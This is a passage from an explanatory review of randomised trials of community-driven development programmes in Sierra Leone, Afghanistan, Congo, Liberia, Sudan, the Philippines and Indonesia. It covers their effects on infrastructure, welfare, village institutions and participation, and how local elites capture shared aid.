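| Indonesia, Kecamatan Development Program | About $8,800 a village | Villages competed for the money |
| Afghanistan, National Solidarity Program | $33,000 a village on average | All adults elected the committee by secret ballot, with equal numbers of men and women |
| Democratic Republic of Congo, Tuungane | About $1 per person a year at first, later $4 | Only four days of technical training in the first phase |
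| Liberia, community-driven reconstruction | About $20,000 for a group of some four villages | Began shortly after a civil war |
| Sudan, Community Development Fund | Nearly $8 per person a year | Aimed to repair relations between residents after war |
| Philippines, KALAHI-CIDSS | Nearly $8 per person a year | Villages competed; about a third won a project each year |

NORC's *Process Evaluation of KALAHI-CIDSS* (2015) cites an earlier World Bank study of the Philippine programme, which found that the best-organised villages won the competition for funding. The villages with the most to learn about organising were therefore the least likely to get practice.

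Participation also took different forms. In that World Bank study, 64% of residents helped prepare and plan projects and 31% helped carry them out, the reverse of the pattern in Sierra Leone. *Community-driven development*, by White, Menon and Waddington, combined 25 evaluations from 21 countries and found a pattern closer to Sierra Leone's. Many people heard about the programme, fewer came to the meeting and fewer still spoke, and people may have taken part in "making bricks, not decisions". Women were half as likely as men to know about the programme.

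It is unclear whether elections or heavy facilitation produce better projects. Comparing countries cannot settle this, because there are only a handful of trials and countries such as Afghanistan and Congo differ in far more than their voting rules. Within Sierra Leone, every participating village got the same package, so Casey and colleagues could not separate the effects of the facilitator and the money.

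### What villages built and earned

Letting villages choose their own projects makes the results harder to measure. If one village digs latrines and the next buys goats, neither latrines nor goats become much more common on average. Researchers therefore convert each outcome to standard deviations and average the results into an index.

Researchers in Sierra Leone drew lots to assign 118 villages to GoBifo, a community-driven development programme, and compared them with 118 villages without it. They interviewed 2,832 households in 2005 and again in 2009. Before analysing the final data, they archived a list of the outcomes they would use, so that they could not pick out flattering results afterwards. Among villages without the programme, 8% had a hut for traditional midwives, 21% a community centre and 46% a latrine. GoBifo raised those shares by 17, 24 and 21 percentage points. Wells and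 primary schools did not become more common, although school buildings were in better condition.

GoBifo villages also had more petty traders (about 3.1 on average, against 2.4) and more kinds of goods on sale, and their households owned more. But Casey and colleagues found no rise in household cash income. Their estimate was consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a sixth.

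The overall index of economic welfare rose by 0.40 SD, but one of its 14 items was whether the village had a bank account, and GoBifo's facilitators had helped open those accounts. The share of villages with one went from 8% to nearly 80%. A rough calculation suggests that this item alone accounted for between a quarter and a half of the 0.40, depending on how it was scaled. Another item was attendance at skills training, which GoBifo grants often paid for directly. The gains in trade and household assets are considerably smaller, but they are better evidence that people were better off.

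The Afghan trial covered 500 villages between 2007 and 2011. Half of the spending went to irrigation and transport, with no measurable improvement in either. With the water and electricity projects, people got more clean drinking water and used more power. Residents felt better off, but their assets, incomes and spending did not rise, which is not very surprising because only 3% of the money went to skills or small businesses.

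In Congo, researchers compared 560 communities three years after the programme began and found no effect on public services, health, schooling, farm output or assets. The estimate for household income was negative. They returned five years later, after a second and larger round of grants with more facilitation. School and clinic buildings were somewhat better, but services, health, education and incomes had not improved.

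Conclusions about the Liberia trial depend on how its outcomes are analysed. The trial compared 42 communities that had the programme with 43 that did not. The original analysis compared outcomes one at a time and found a few gains in public goods and almost none in welfare. Casey combined the same data into indices and found no gain in public goods and a modest gain in welfare.

Sudan's trial was small, with 16 of its 24 communities receiving the programme, and it focused on trust and social ties. In Indonesia, the main evaluations compared similar subdistricts instead of assigning the programme at random, so hidden differences between them could bias the results. The second phase of the Kecamatan Development Program raised consumption by 11 percentage points among the poorest households but had no effect overall, and the richest fifth did worse. The successor programme raised average consumption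 per person by 9 percentage points. The poorest households gained most, but households headed by women showed no measurable gain.

White and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their wider set of studies. CDD gives people better schools, clinics and water supplies and slightly improves health, but children do not learn more.

### Pooling four trials

Casey combines the four trials that measured both public goods and economic welfare. Each trial *j* supplies an estimate β<sub>j</sub> and a standard error σ<sub>j</sub>, which measures how far chance would typically push the estimate from the truth. More precise trials count for more. The pooled effect is

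β* = Σ(β<sub>j</sub> / σ<sub>j</sub>²) ÷ Σ(1 / σ<sub>j</sub>²)

and its standard error is

σ* = √(1 ÷ Σ(1 / σ<sub>j</sub>²))

| | Public goods, SD (standard error) | Economic welfare, SD (standard error) | Weight in welfare average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 0.123 (0.029) | 0.015 (0.017) | 67% |
| Congo | 0.013 (0.085) | −0.090 (0.060) | 5% |
| Liberia | −0.027 (0.058) | 0.089 (0.032) | 19% |
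| Sierra Leone | 0.204 (0.039) | 0.376 (0.047) | 9% |
| All four | 0.120 (0.021) | 0.055 (0.014) | 100% |
| Without Sierra Leone | 0.086 (0.025) | 0.024 (0.015) | |

For welfare, the weights are 1/0.017² = 3,460 for Afghanistan, 278 for Congo, 977 for Liberia and 453 for Sierra Leone, totaling about 5,167. Multiplying each estimate by its weight gives 52, −25, 87 and 170, which sum to 284. The pooled effect is therefore 284/5,167 = 0.055 SD. This is about four times its standard error of 1/√5,167 = 0.014, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an effect this large.

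But 170 of the 284 comes from Sierra Leone, which has only 9% of the weight. Without Sierra Leone, the welfare effect falls to 0.024 SD. That is less than twice its standard error of 0.015, so the true effect could easily be zero. Even an effect of 0.024 SD would move a village in the middle of the range past only about one in every hundred others.

The formula also treats the four trials as measurements of a single common effect. That is hard to believe because Sierra Leone's estimate is almost seven of its own standard errors above the pooled figure. A standard alternative lets the true effect vary between countries. It gives a higher average of about 0.10 SD, but with a standard error of 0.08, so it can't rule out zero either. Casey warns that the programmes and settings differ widely and that a few new trials could move the averages.

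The public goods result is more robust. Without Sierra Leone, the effect falls from 0.120 to 0.086 standard deviations but is still more than three times its standard error. The result does depend on two countries, since Liberia and Congo together show no gain.

### The Philippine trial

The largest test since then comes from the Philippines. J-PAL's *Community Driven Development in the Philippines* describes how researchers grouped 198 municipalities into pairs of similar neighbours and held public lotteries to decide which one in each pair would get the programme. They interviewed 30 households in one village in each municipality, 5,940 in all. IPA's *Kalahi-CIDSS Impact Evaluation Third Round Report* (2018) gives the final results, after about three yearly cycles of projects.

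The Millennium Challenge Corporation, the American aid agency that paid for much of the programme, summarised the results in *Local Infrastructure Investments Deliver Benefits in the Philippines* (2018). People spent less time and money getting water and reached schools, clinics and markets more easily. More children enrolled in school and there were fewer pupils per teacher, but poverty did not change.

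Rice yields per hectare unexpectedly fell where roads improved, which cancelled out most of the programme's calculated benefits. MCC had forecast an annual economic return of 12.6%, above the 10% it requires before investing. The evaluation estimated a return of 3%, or 28% without the rice losses.

MCC suspects that better roads led smallholders to give up rice. Smallholders usually get more rice per hectare than larger farms do, so their leaving would explain the fall in average yield. If so, some of the "loss" may be farmers moving to better-paid work, and the true return would be higher than 3%. The evaluators did not design the study to find out why farmers stopped growing rice.

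Another reason the trial probably understates the programme's effects is that municipalities in the comparison group began a successor programme in 2015, before the final survey. By then, most of the comparison villages had gone through its preparatory meetings and 7% had received a project, compared with 75% of villages in the main group.

### Compared with what?

Every trial described so far compared a CDD programme with no programme. Such trials can show whether villages use the money well, but a government wants to know whether villages would use it better than the local council. Casey wrote in 2018 that nobody had run that comparison and called it a priority.

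The closest substitute is evidence on costs. *Community-driven development, infrastructure, and public services* (Leight, Clark and Reynolds, 2026), a brief from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports that Indonesian villages built roads, bridges and water systems for about half the usual cost, or a third less than usual after counting residents' unpaid labour. Projects in Burkina Faso and the Philippines cost between 20% and 80% of the estimated government price. But the government prices in these comparisons are estimates, and the source does not explain how it made those for Burkina Faso and the Philippines. A full comparison would also have to include the cost of facilitation. With overheads as high as GoBifo's, a latrine built at half price would cost as much as one built at full price, before counting the government's own overheads.

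The brief calls CDD reliable and often cheaper than government projects. Spark Microgrants, an organisation that works on CDD, funded the brief, and two of its three authors work or used to work there. It has not been independently peer reviewed. Most of the individual findings come from published research, but the conclusions sometimes go further than the studies support. For example, Leight and colleagues suggest that community-built infrastructure lasts longer than top-down projects. They contrast an 11-year follow-up in Sierra Leone with donor-funded boreholes in Kenya, about half of which had failed within ten years. But the Kenyan boreholes also relied on community committees for upkeep, so they are a poor example of top-down projects.

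MCC suggests more research on whether communities would get better buildings if residents still chose the projects but somebody else managed the construction. In the Philippines, 93% of the people surveyed thought their village had picked the most important projects, so residents seem to choose well, but that doesn't show whether they are also the best people to manage the construction.

There also appears to be no trial that gave some villages a community grant and others the same amount as cash split among households. The closest is the one in IPA's *Benchmarking a Nutrition Program Against Cash Transfers in Rwanda*, which had four groups of villages. One got a nutrition and sanitation programme, another got cash grants that cost the donor the same amount, a third got larger cash grants and the last got nothing. The programme was not a community grant, but the same design would work for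 testing one.

A GoBifo grant came to about $100 per household over three and a half years, and the programme spent roughly as much again on running costs. A cash trial of equal cost would give each household something like $200, less the cost of delivery. Cash would also spare people the many hours of meetings that Casey describes as a tax on poor people's time. A household could buy roofing or a goat with $200, but it would have to persuade its neighbours to pool their money to build a community centre.

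## Does running a shared fund leave people with more say?

GoBifo's designers hoped that villages would keep including women and young people in decisions after the staff and money had gone. Surveys are a weak test of this, because after three years of talk about inclusion, people know which answers a visitor wants to hear. Research teams therefore set up new decisions outside the programmes, in villages that had taken part and villages that had not, and watched what people did.

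### Salt or batteries

In Sierra Leone the team did this in 2009, as GoBifo was ending. It offered each of the 236 villages in the trial a gift for taking part, either bags of salt or a crate of batteries, and residents had to agree on which. The visitors stood back and noted how many people came, how long they talked, who spoke and whether anybody called for a vote.

In villages without GoBifo, about 20 women came to the meeting and two of them spoke. Men spoke roughly twice as often as women. Women in GoBifo villages were no more likely to attend or speak, and the chief was just as likely to dominate. Casey and colleagues combined 33 measures of the meeting into one index, and GoBifo's effect on it was 0.00 SD, with a standard error of 0.04. That makes even a fairly small effect, above about 0.08 SD in either direction, unlikely.

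The team also gave every village vouchers for a third off the price of building materials at local shops. Residents had to raise the rest of the money themselves, but they could resell the materials at once, so a village that organised a collection was very unlikely to lose money. About half of the villages used the vouchers. GoBifo villages used them no more often than the others, so three and a half years of running projects together had not made it noticeably easier to raise money for the next one.

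### Cash in Congo, matched gifts in Liberia, games in Sudan

The Congolese test came closest to repeating the programme without its rules. Researchers offered villages $1,000 for a project of their choice, with few conditions, and followed the money through audits, household surveys and observation. Casey reports that villages that had been through Tuungane, the Congolese programme, handled the grant no differently from villages that had not. The same kinds of people took charge and chose the project in the same way. Auditors could account for no more of the money, and no more people benefited. At the meetings where researchers announced the grant, 71% of the speakers were men.

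Liberia produced the one clearly positive result. Each community could receive up to $420 for a project, depending on how much 24 randomly chosen residents put into a common pot rather than kept. Residents of communities that had been through the programme gave 17 Liberian dollars more on average, a rise of 7.5%. The standard error was 8 Liberian dollars, so the true gain could be from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. The whole gain came from mixed groups of men and women, and the programme made no difference in women-only groups. James Fearon and his co-researchers think the programme taught people to cope with an unfamiliar situation, whereas women already had their own associations and knew how to work together.

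In Sudan, 24 residents of each community played games with real money in which they could give to a needy family, trust a neighbour with a sum or pay into a common fund. People from programme communities were slightly less generous, by 0.12 standard deviations (standard error 0.08), but this could easily be chance. They also had, if anything, fewer social ties with one another. The trial covered only 24 communities, so on its own it is weak evidence. A further test, in which Afghan councils handed out food aid, gave mixed results.

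### Seats for women

Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme made the biggest break with custom, because its councils were split evenly between men and women, and in much of rural Afghanistan women took no part in public meetings. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2015), in *The National Solidarity Programme*, used the 500-village trial to measure how this affected women.

By 2011 the share of village assemblies with at least one woman had more than doubled. Women's involvement in settling disputes had risen by 21% and in allocating aid by 14%. Women were 13% more likely to have visited the next village in the past year, and men's acceptance of women on village councils had risen by 22%. These changes lasted after the building work finished, but the improvement in villagers' opinion of the government mostly faded once the money was spent.

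But the programme brought no new people into the core group that ran the village. Women had no more say in household decisions and were no more likely to earn money. Casey adds that they did not feel better represented by the councils. She found a positive effect, at least marginally significant, on about 26 (32%) of 82 outcomes concerning women. Chance alone would produce about four, so the programme did change some outcomes, but the average effect was only about 0.03 standard deviations.

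Men's satisfaction with local leaders' work fell by 8%, and their dissatisfaction with leaders' recent decisions almost doubled. Beath and colleagues suspect that villages were left with both an elected council and the customary elders, and no clear rule about which was responsible for what. The programme disputed this finding. Another possibility is that villagers had come to expect more, since their wish to change their leaders' decisions also rose and stayed higher. Answers to a survey question about satisfaction cannot show whether leaders got worse or villagers became more demanding.

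Congo's programme required randomly chosen villages to give women half of the committee seats. The quota raised women's share of seats from 31% to 47%, but the committees chose the same kinds of projects, attitudes to women did not change, and villages with the quota handled the later $1,000 grant no differently from the others.

Quotas have done more in India, where the law reserves some village council seats for women. Casey and colleagues cite studies showing that the quotas shifted spending towards things women wanted and reduced voters' bias against female candidates. They suggest that a quota's effect depends on what the seats control. An Indian village council is a formal part of the state with a sizeable annual budget. A GoBifo committee had $4,700 in total, and chiefdom officials had as much control over it as over similar bodies in villages without the programme. GoBifo encouraged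 chiefs to include people but never tried to reduce the chiefs' power.

### Habits that stayed inside the project

Susan Wong of the World Bank calls this pattern the "project bubble". People follow the new rules while they are spending the programme's money and go back to their usual ways for everything else. John Voss, who evaluated the Indonesian programmes, describes villagers meeting the requirements without embracing the principles behind them. Casey argues that people revert because the reward for using the new procedures ends with the grants. After that, residents would keep the procedures only if they liked them enough and were willing to confront whoever did well under the old ones.

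The programmes may also have been trying to solve a problem that villages did not have. Designers assumed that people needed to learn to trust one another and work together, but 95% of people surveyed in Sierra Leone, 93% in Congo and 85% in Afghanistan said they would trust a neighbour to handle money for them. Their links to people with power or funds were much weaker. In the comparison villages, only 6% of people in Sudan had approached an influential person about a community problem in the past three years, and only 5% in Congo had lobbied the government or a charity for help. Casey finds little sign that the programmes improved these links either. If she is right, better meetings among neighbours would add little to a village's collective decision power, because the decisions that held it back were made elsewhere.

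### Too soon, or too strict?

Michael Woolcock, a social scientist at the World Bank, objected that three and a half years was too short a period for Casey and colleagues to judge the results. Institutions change slowly and unevenly, he said, so an early finding of no effect might come before a later gain.

Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder thought that Casey and colleagues' statistical method was too strict. Casey and colleagues had good reason to stick to their archived list of outcomes, because they show that by picking suitable results from the same data, they could have told two opposite and equally false stories about GoBifo's effect on village institutions. But a fixed list can miss real effects that nobody predicted. Anderson and Magruder used more flexible methods, including one that searches part of the data for promising results and tests them on the rest. They found short-run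 gains on several individual measures of institutional change, scattered across different categories. They also found that GoBifo worked less well in larger villages, both in providing public goods and in getting people to participate. This may be because big groups are harder to organise, but larger villages also had less money per person, since every village received the same sum.

Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023) answered Woolcock in *Long-Run Effects of Aid* by resurveying all 236 villages in 2016, 11 years after the programme began.

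| Effect of GoBifo, in SD | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Project organisation, public goods and economic welfare combined | 0.298 | 0.204 |
| Project organisation (such as a committee, bank account and plan) | 0.703 | 0.253 |
| Local public goods | 0.204 | 0.228 |
| Economic welfare | 0.376 | 0.240 |
| Institutions, all measures taken that year | 0.028 | 0.066 |
| Institutions, only measures taken the same way in both years | 0.086 | 0.065 |

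The GoBifo villages kept their lead in facilities. In 2009 they had on average 3.7 of 12 standard facilities in working order, compared with 2.7 in other villages, and in 2016 they had 3.5, compared with 2.5. Part of their economic lead disappeared because the other villages caught up during a decade of national growth.

The effect on institutions was 0.066 SD with a standard error of 0.025, so it is probably not zero. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower figure, 0.059.) But it is tiny, enough to move a village in the middle of the range past fewer than three in every hundred others. The rise from 0.028 to 0.066 is weak support for Woolcock because the 2016 survey did not include households and so lacked about half of the earlier measures. On the measures that match, the effect fell from 0.086 in 2009 to 0.065 in 2016. Neither the rise nor the fall is statistically significant,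 so there is no sign that institutions were slowly improving unnoticed. The 2009 figure on the matching measures gives some support to Anderson and Magruder, since it suggests a small early gain.

The details are less encouraging than the average. Only three of the nine categories showed any improvement, and none of the three improvements was statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of categories. Part of the gain in "collective action" came from counting the village development committee itself. The gain in trust was mostly trust in charities and in people from outside the village, who had brought money.

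GoBifo villages' lead in having a committee also shrank, from about 40 percentage points in 2009 to 17 in 2016. They were no more likely than other villages to have a development plan for a committee to carry out, and the ward committee, their link to elected government, no longer visited them more often.

These follow-up results may even slightly overstate what the original programme achieved, because the programme shrank after 2009 rather than stopping. Between 2010 and 2016 it gave 60 of the 118 GoBifo villages another $1,300 each and kept staff on the payroll. The two phases cost about $5 million in total.

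### What the experts expected

Before analysing the 2016 data, Casey and colleagues asked 126 people to predict the results. Some were officials in Sierra Leone or at agencies such as the World Bank, and others were academics or economics students. Their average forecast for the effect on infrastructure and economic activity was 0.218 standard deviations, close to the actual 0.204, although individual forecasts ranged from zero to 0.5.

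The forecasters disagreed more about institutions. Officials and students in Sierra Leone expected an effect of about 0.25 SD, nearly four times the actual figure. Eleven of the 23 academics predicted exactly zero, which was slightly too low. The researchers had expected 0.008 SD, which was also too low. Officials' optimism might lead them to keep choosing such programmes for the sake of a political change that hardly happens. Their forecasts may also reflect unfamiliarity with standard deviations, which few people use outside academic research.

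In 2016 the district councils ran a contest for small building grants of $2,500. Experts predicted that 36% of villages without GoBifo would enter, and one thought the sum was too small to attract many, but 98% entered. This fits Casey's suggestion that villages can already organise themselves when somebody offers them something worthwhile.

### The more favourable reading

Leight, Clark and Reynolds (2026) are more hopeful in *Community-driven development, governance, and collective action*. They conclude that CDD "generally increases local participation in governance" and that the institutions it creates can last and adapt to crises. Spark Microgrants funded both this paper and its companion, their IFPRI brief on infrastructure.

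Assessments of community-driven development differ partly because they count different things. Some include higher attendance at village meetings in Laos, among poor women as well as others, more voting in Afghanistan, and more women on Congolese committees. Casey gives more weight to whether people decide other matters differently once the programme's rules no longer apply. A supporter of these programmes could reasonably reply that three years of taking part is worth something in itself, even if the habit doesn't spread.

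Their claim that institutions adapt to crises is weaker, because it rests on two cases. The first is the Ebola epidemic, which killed about 4,000 people in Sierra Leone from 2014. Leight and colleagues write that CDD communities managed it better, citing the 11-year follow-up, but the follow-up gives much weaker support for this. GoBifo's effect on an index of 13 measures of knowledge and response was 0.042 SD, with a standard error of 0.036. Villages did somewhat better on the four measures of action, such as passing local by-laws or setting up a task force, but these gains are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The only clear gain was in Bonthe, a district with five suspected cases. In Bombali, the other study district, there were 1,050 suspected cases and GoBifo's effect was zero.

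Another Sierra Leonean programme does suggest that community work can help in an epidemic. Before the outbreak, it brought residents and clinic staff together to monitor local health care. During the epidemic, people in those areas reported more cases, and fewer of the reported patients died. That programme focused on health care and built trust in the clinics people would need, whereas GoBifo taught villages to manage building projects.

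The other case is Afghanistan. Michael Callen and co-authors studied a cash aid programme that began in 2022, after the Taliban had taken power, and that used the village councils to identify who should receive the money. Leight and colleagues take this as evidence that the councils survived the fall of the government that had created them, but they survived only in a narrow sense. *The Fate of Village Councils* (Bjelica 2024) draws on more than 50 interviews with men in 21 provinces between November 2022 and June 2024. Many councils were still meeting in late 2022, but almost all the interviewees said theirs had lost its earlier responsibilities. By 2023 most councils were symbolic, and the authorities dealt instead with a village representative they had approved or appointed.

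Bjelica's interviewees also used the name of the programme's councils interchangeably with *shura*, the name of the much older traditional village council. The councils that still existed in 2022 may therefore owe their survival less to the programme than to a custom that had already outlasted several governments. The programme itself had added seats for women, but in the main interviews all but one man said that women no longer sat on their council, and many of them regretted it.

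On 23 May 2024 the Taliban's leader abolished the programme's councils. The decree also gave religious councils a part in decisions about aid projects, according to ACAPS's *Second update on Taliban Decrees* (2024). The IFPRI brief, published almost two years later, does not mention the decree. The programme's councils were useful to poor families when they helped aid agencies list them, but they had little collective decision power, since they could not stop the state from abolishing them.

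The long-run evidence from Congo is also discouraging. Eight years after Tuungane began, Eric Mvukiyehe and Peter van der Windt found that it had no effect on inclusion or local institutions. But Tuungane had little effect early on, so Sierra Leone's GoBifo is a better test of whether gains last. It is also a more favourable test, because GoBifo spent an unusually large share of its budget on changing how villages made decisions.

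### Skill against voice

The contest for $2,500 grants also allowed a comparison with a different way of improving village decisions. *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2018) tested a low-cost method of getting skilled people to do work that chiefs usually kept for themselves. Chiefs in rural Sierra Leone are mostly elderly and rule for life, and only 35% of those in the study had been to school. To compete for one of the 20 grants, each village had to submit a three-page proposal with a budget.

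At a public meeting, each village nominated five people other than the chief who might write a good proposal. The nominees and the chief then took a written test of reading, arithmetic and experience with projects, which included working out the cost of a cement floor for drying crops. A lottery on a tablet decided whether the visiting supervisor would publicly advise residents to put the highest-scoring nominee in charge or to leave it to the chief. He wrote the recommended name on the form and handed it over, but he could not make anyone follow his advice.

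The chief or his staff still chose the project in 45% of villages where the supervisor recommended the top scorer, compared with 80% where he recommended the chief. Even so, recommending the top scorer raised the quality of proposals by 0.397 SD, as judged by reviewers with no stake in the result. It also raised a village's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, in a contest that fewer than one in ten entrants won. Subsidising a one-day training course for the chosen person improved proposals by another 0.339 SD.

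GoBifo, by contrast, had no detectable effect on the quality of proposals or on the chance of winning. Visitors again observed the meetings where residents picked their nominees. Across 11 measures of those meetings and the response to the contest, GoBifo's effect was 0.009 SD. The one hint of a change was that chiefs and their staff chose the project in 51% of GoBifo villages and 64% of the others, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The advice and testing had cost $231 per village, while GoBifo's first phase had cost about $5,325, not counting the grants.

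The price comparison slightly understates the value of GoBifo, which also produced buildings that lasted. The cheap method works only where people have already gained skills at school, and Sierra Leone and its donors had spent millions on education since the war. The contest also rewarded good paperwork, which doesn't guarantee a good project. When a team visited the 20 winners in 2018, 70% of the projects were working. The four run by chiefs seemed to have done slightly better, though four is far too few to judge by.

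The nudge did not give most residents more say. The top scorers were on average 20 years younger than the chiefs, and 98% of them had been to school, but nearly all were men. Residents took part by choosing the nominees at one meeting. Power then passed from an old man to a younger, better-educated one, which improved the village's chances of getting money from the council. The nudge would do no more than GoBifo to give women or poor families a voice, though it would cost much less.

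### What taking part costs

Programmes rarely count the time they ask of people. Villagers attend meetings to choose, plan, budget for, carry out and oversee a project, and they usually also give money or unpaid labour to build it. This is why Casey calls participation a tax. Someone who spends a day at a meeting loses a day at the farm or the market, whether or not the project is useful to her.

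Quotas make the burden of attending meetings fall hardest on the people who can least spare the time. Suppose a village must have three women from poor families on its committee, and each must attend 30 half-day meetings. Each woman loses 15 working days. No rule requires a prosperous farmer to attend, so he can stay at home and still use the new road as much as they do. The women may think the time well spent if they gain influence. But in Sierra Leone and Congo, women spoke no more often after the programmes than before, so it is harder to say what they got in return.

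Longer meetings may not produce better decisions. In an Indonesian experiment, residents met to rank their neighbours from richest to poorest so that cash could go to the neediest, and their rankings became less accurate as the meeting went on.

Participation can still be worthwhile. Indonesian villagers who voted directly on their projects were much more satisfied than those whose representatives had chosen, even though the projects hardly differed. Voting also takes far less time than sitting on a committee. But Casey found no trial that varied the amount of participation to see how much a programme needs. She thinks some is probably necessary for the gains in buildings and incomes. The strongest practical reason to insist on participation is still Bardhan's worry that local bosses will otherwise take the money.

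## Who captures shared money, and what stops them?

In 1787 James Madison argued in the *Federalist Papers*, a series of essays defending the proposed American constitution, that a faction can dominate a small community more easily than a large republic. If he was right, the small scale that lets village grants draw on local knowledge also makes it easier for a few families to control the money.

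### Where insiders take more

Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, use a model of elections to work out when Madison's argument holds. Voters are poor, middle-income or rich. In each class, some voters know what the parties' policies would do for them and vote accordingly, while campaign spending sways the rest. The poor are the least likely to know. Only the rich have a lobby, which funds parties in return for policies that favor the rich.

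A party that wants to win then behaves as if it were adding up everybody's welfare but counting some people more than others. Each poor or middle-income person counts for α, the informed share of their class. Each rich person counts for

α<sub>r</sub> + ℓχ*G*

where α<sub>r</sub> is the informed share of the rich, ℓ is the share of rich people who pay into the lobby, and *G* is the party's chance of winning. The last term, χ, is the power of campaign money to win votes, which grows with the number of uninformed voters.

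In a hypothetical district, 60% of people are poor, 30% are middle-income and 10% are rich, and 20%, 50% and 90% of these groups, respectively, are informed. Informed voters make up 12% + 15% + 9% = 36% of the district, so χ is 0.64 if it equals the uninformed share. With an even race and half of the rich funding the lobby, a rich person's weight is 0.9 + (0.5 × 0.64 × 0.5) = 1.06, and a poor person's is 0.2. If 60% of the poor were informed instead, a poor person's weight would rise to 0.6, and a rich person's would fall to 1.00 because campaign money would have fewer people to sway. A rich person would then count for less than twice as much as a poor person, down from more than five times.

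If districts were all alike, voters were equally informed about local and national politics, and the rich were equally organised at both levels, a lobby of the rich would have the same influence over local and national government. In practice, several things can give it more influence locally. National politics gets more news coverage, so people may know less about their own council. A few landowners who live near one another can organise more easily than the rich of an entire country, as Madison argued. Many districts are also strongholds of a single party, and a lobby gets more for its money from a party that is almost sure to win. The national race can still be close if the strongholds of opposing parties balance out.

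Other conditions protect local government from capture. Local election results may be harder to predict, so lobbies have less reason to fund the favourite. A national campaign can also spend its money where votes cost least to win, usually in unequal districts with many uninformed voters, so a lobby's money may buy more influence nationally. Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that moving power to local government may increase capture in very unequal districts and reduce it in more equal ones.

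In one programme in Bangladesh, local choices did better than central ones at getting food to the poor. The programme, which Casey describes citing a study by Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion, gave food to poor families who kept their children in school. Nearly all of its success in reaching the poor came from choices made inside villages. The central government, which divided the food between villages, did not favour the poorer ones.

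Village grant committees have fewer safeguards than the councils in the model. Many of their members never face a competitive election, and the state does not hire or formally oversee them. In Sierra Leone the most powerful person in the village is often a chief who rules for life, so no rival party can replace him if he takes grant money.

### What goes missing

People use "elite capture" for quite different kinds of behaviour. A headman might steal money meant for cement, give the building jobs to his nephews, or persuade the village to put the well beside his own house. An auditor checking receipts could catch the theft, but would probably miss the favouritism and would see nothing wrong with the well's location.

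Casey and colleagues checked for theft in Sierra Leone's GoBifo project by asking village residents to confirm 273 payments from its accounts. Residents confirmed 86.5% of them. For the rest, either the village's records showed a much smaller sum than the project's accounts, or residents had received building materials and could not say what they were worth. GoBifo's accountants produced a signed voucher for every disputed payment, so some of the discrepancies may be due to bad record-keeping. But residents would not have known if a committee member and a shopkeeper had agreed on an inflated bill.

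In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured theft more directly on village roads in Java that the Kecamatan Development Program paid for. Once a road was finished, engineers dug ten holes in it at random spots, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the layers of sand, rocks and gravel that villagers had laid over the dirt track. The team also collected prices from suppliers and buyers outside the village and asked workers what the project had paid them. Because some sand always blows off the truck, the team built four short roads to learn how much material disappears without any theft.

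On average, villages reported spending about 24% more than the engineers could account for. In villages that faced only the usual small chance of a government audit, the gap was 27.7%. Almost all of the gap was in quantities. Villages reported fair prices, which anyone could check at a shop, but billed for rocks that were never used on the road. Some officials also persuaded residents to work for nothing, billed the project for their wages and kept the money.

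Digging up a road reveals losses that a list of payments cannot, so these figures do not mean theft was twice as common in Indonesia as in Sierra Leone. Olken also found that a larger share went missing where the budget per kilometre was higher. A government therefore can't cover the theft by adding a quarter to every grant.

### Favours for friends and relatives

Casey and colleagues tested for favouritism with a gift that a chief could easily have kept. They gave each of their 236 villages a large plastic tarpaulin, which people in Sierra Leone use to patch leaking roofs or dry grain. When they returned unannounced five months later, about 90% of the villages were using the tarpaulin, and 86% of those had put it to a public use, such as a shared drying floor. Some 57% of households said they had benefited directly. Villages that had been through GoBifo did no better than the others.

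This is encouraging, but the researchers handed over the tarpaulin at an open meeting, so everyone there knew it belonged to the village. Casey and colleagues suggest that more chiefs might have kept it if they had received it privately, as sometimes happens with aid. A tarpaulin is also worth far less than a grant, and people can easily see it on a roof.

Cash and food for the poor create a bigger temptation, because somebody has to decide who counts as poor. In their Indonesian experiment, Vivi Alatas and co-authors compared meetings where residents ranked their neighbours with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from things an official can see, such as its roof or motorbike. The meetings were slightly worse at finding the households that spent the least, but people were much happier with the results, and the researchers found no sign that local leaders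 had skewed the rankings.

The later paper *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas et al.) estimates how much favouritism reduced the benefit of several Indonesian welfare programmes. People with formal positions and their relatives made up at most 15% of the population, and were at most 8 percentage points more likely to receive benefits than others at the same living standard. At most about 12 households in every 1,000 (8% of 15%) therefore received benefits because of their connections. These households were only about 9% better off than everyone else, so giving them the money wasted little of its value. Ending the favouritism would have raised the benefit of the programmes by less than 1%. Informal leaders, such as respected elders, were less likely than others to receive benefits.

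Maria Basurto, Pascaline Dupas and Jonathan Robinson came to a similar view of Malawi, where chiefs decided which households received subsidised food and farm supplies. The chiefs favoured their relatives, but this took little away from the neediest. They also tended to give farm supplies to the households whose harvests would increase most, so the village produced more than if the poorest had received everything. Basurto, Dupas and Robinson think the village as a whole may have been better off, since people in rural Malawi often share food. But a poor family might reasonably prefer its own fertiliser to a neighbour's promise of maize, which the neighbour might not keep.

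Favouritism looks like a small problem in the places where researchers have measured it, but these findings don't show that theft is small. Olken notes that the share of rice missing from an Indonesian subsidised food programme was similar to the share of money missing from the road projects. Households on a beneficiary list lose out to that kind of theft even if the list is perfectly fair.

### Who writes the list

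A leader who neither steals nor favours his relatives can still decide what the village builds. To detect this, researchers have to know what people wanted before the decision, and leaders and residents must have wanted different things. In the Philippines, Julien Labonne and Robert Chase found no sign that the chosen projects suited richer or better-educated households more than others. But Casey points out that these households had wanted much the same things as everyone else, so the finding doesn't show whether they had more influence over the choice.

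Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, ran a better test in 250 villages of Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme. Before the programme began, they asked ten randomly chosen men in each village, a group of male leaders and a group of influential women what the village should build if it had $60,000. A lottery then decided how each village would choose its projects after electing a council. In half of the villages, all adults could vote by secret ballot and the most popular projects won. In the other half, the council chose the projects itself after a public meeting to discuss them. In both halves, the council wrote the list of possible projects.

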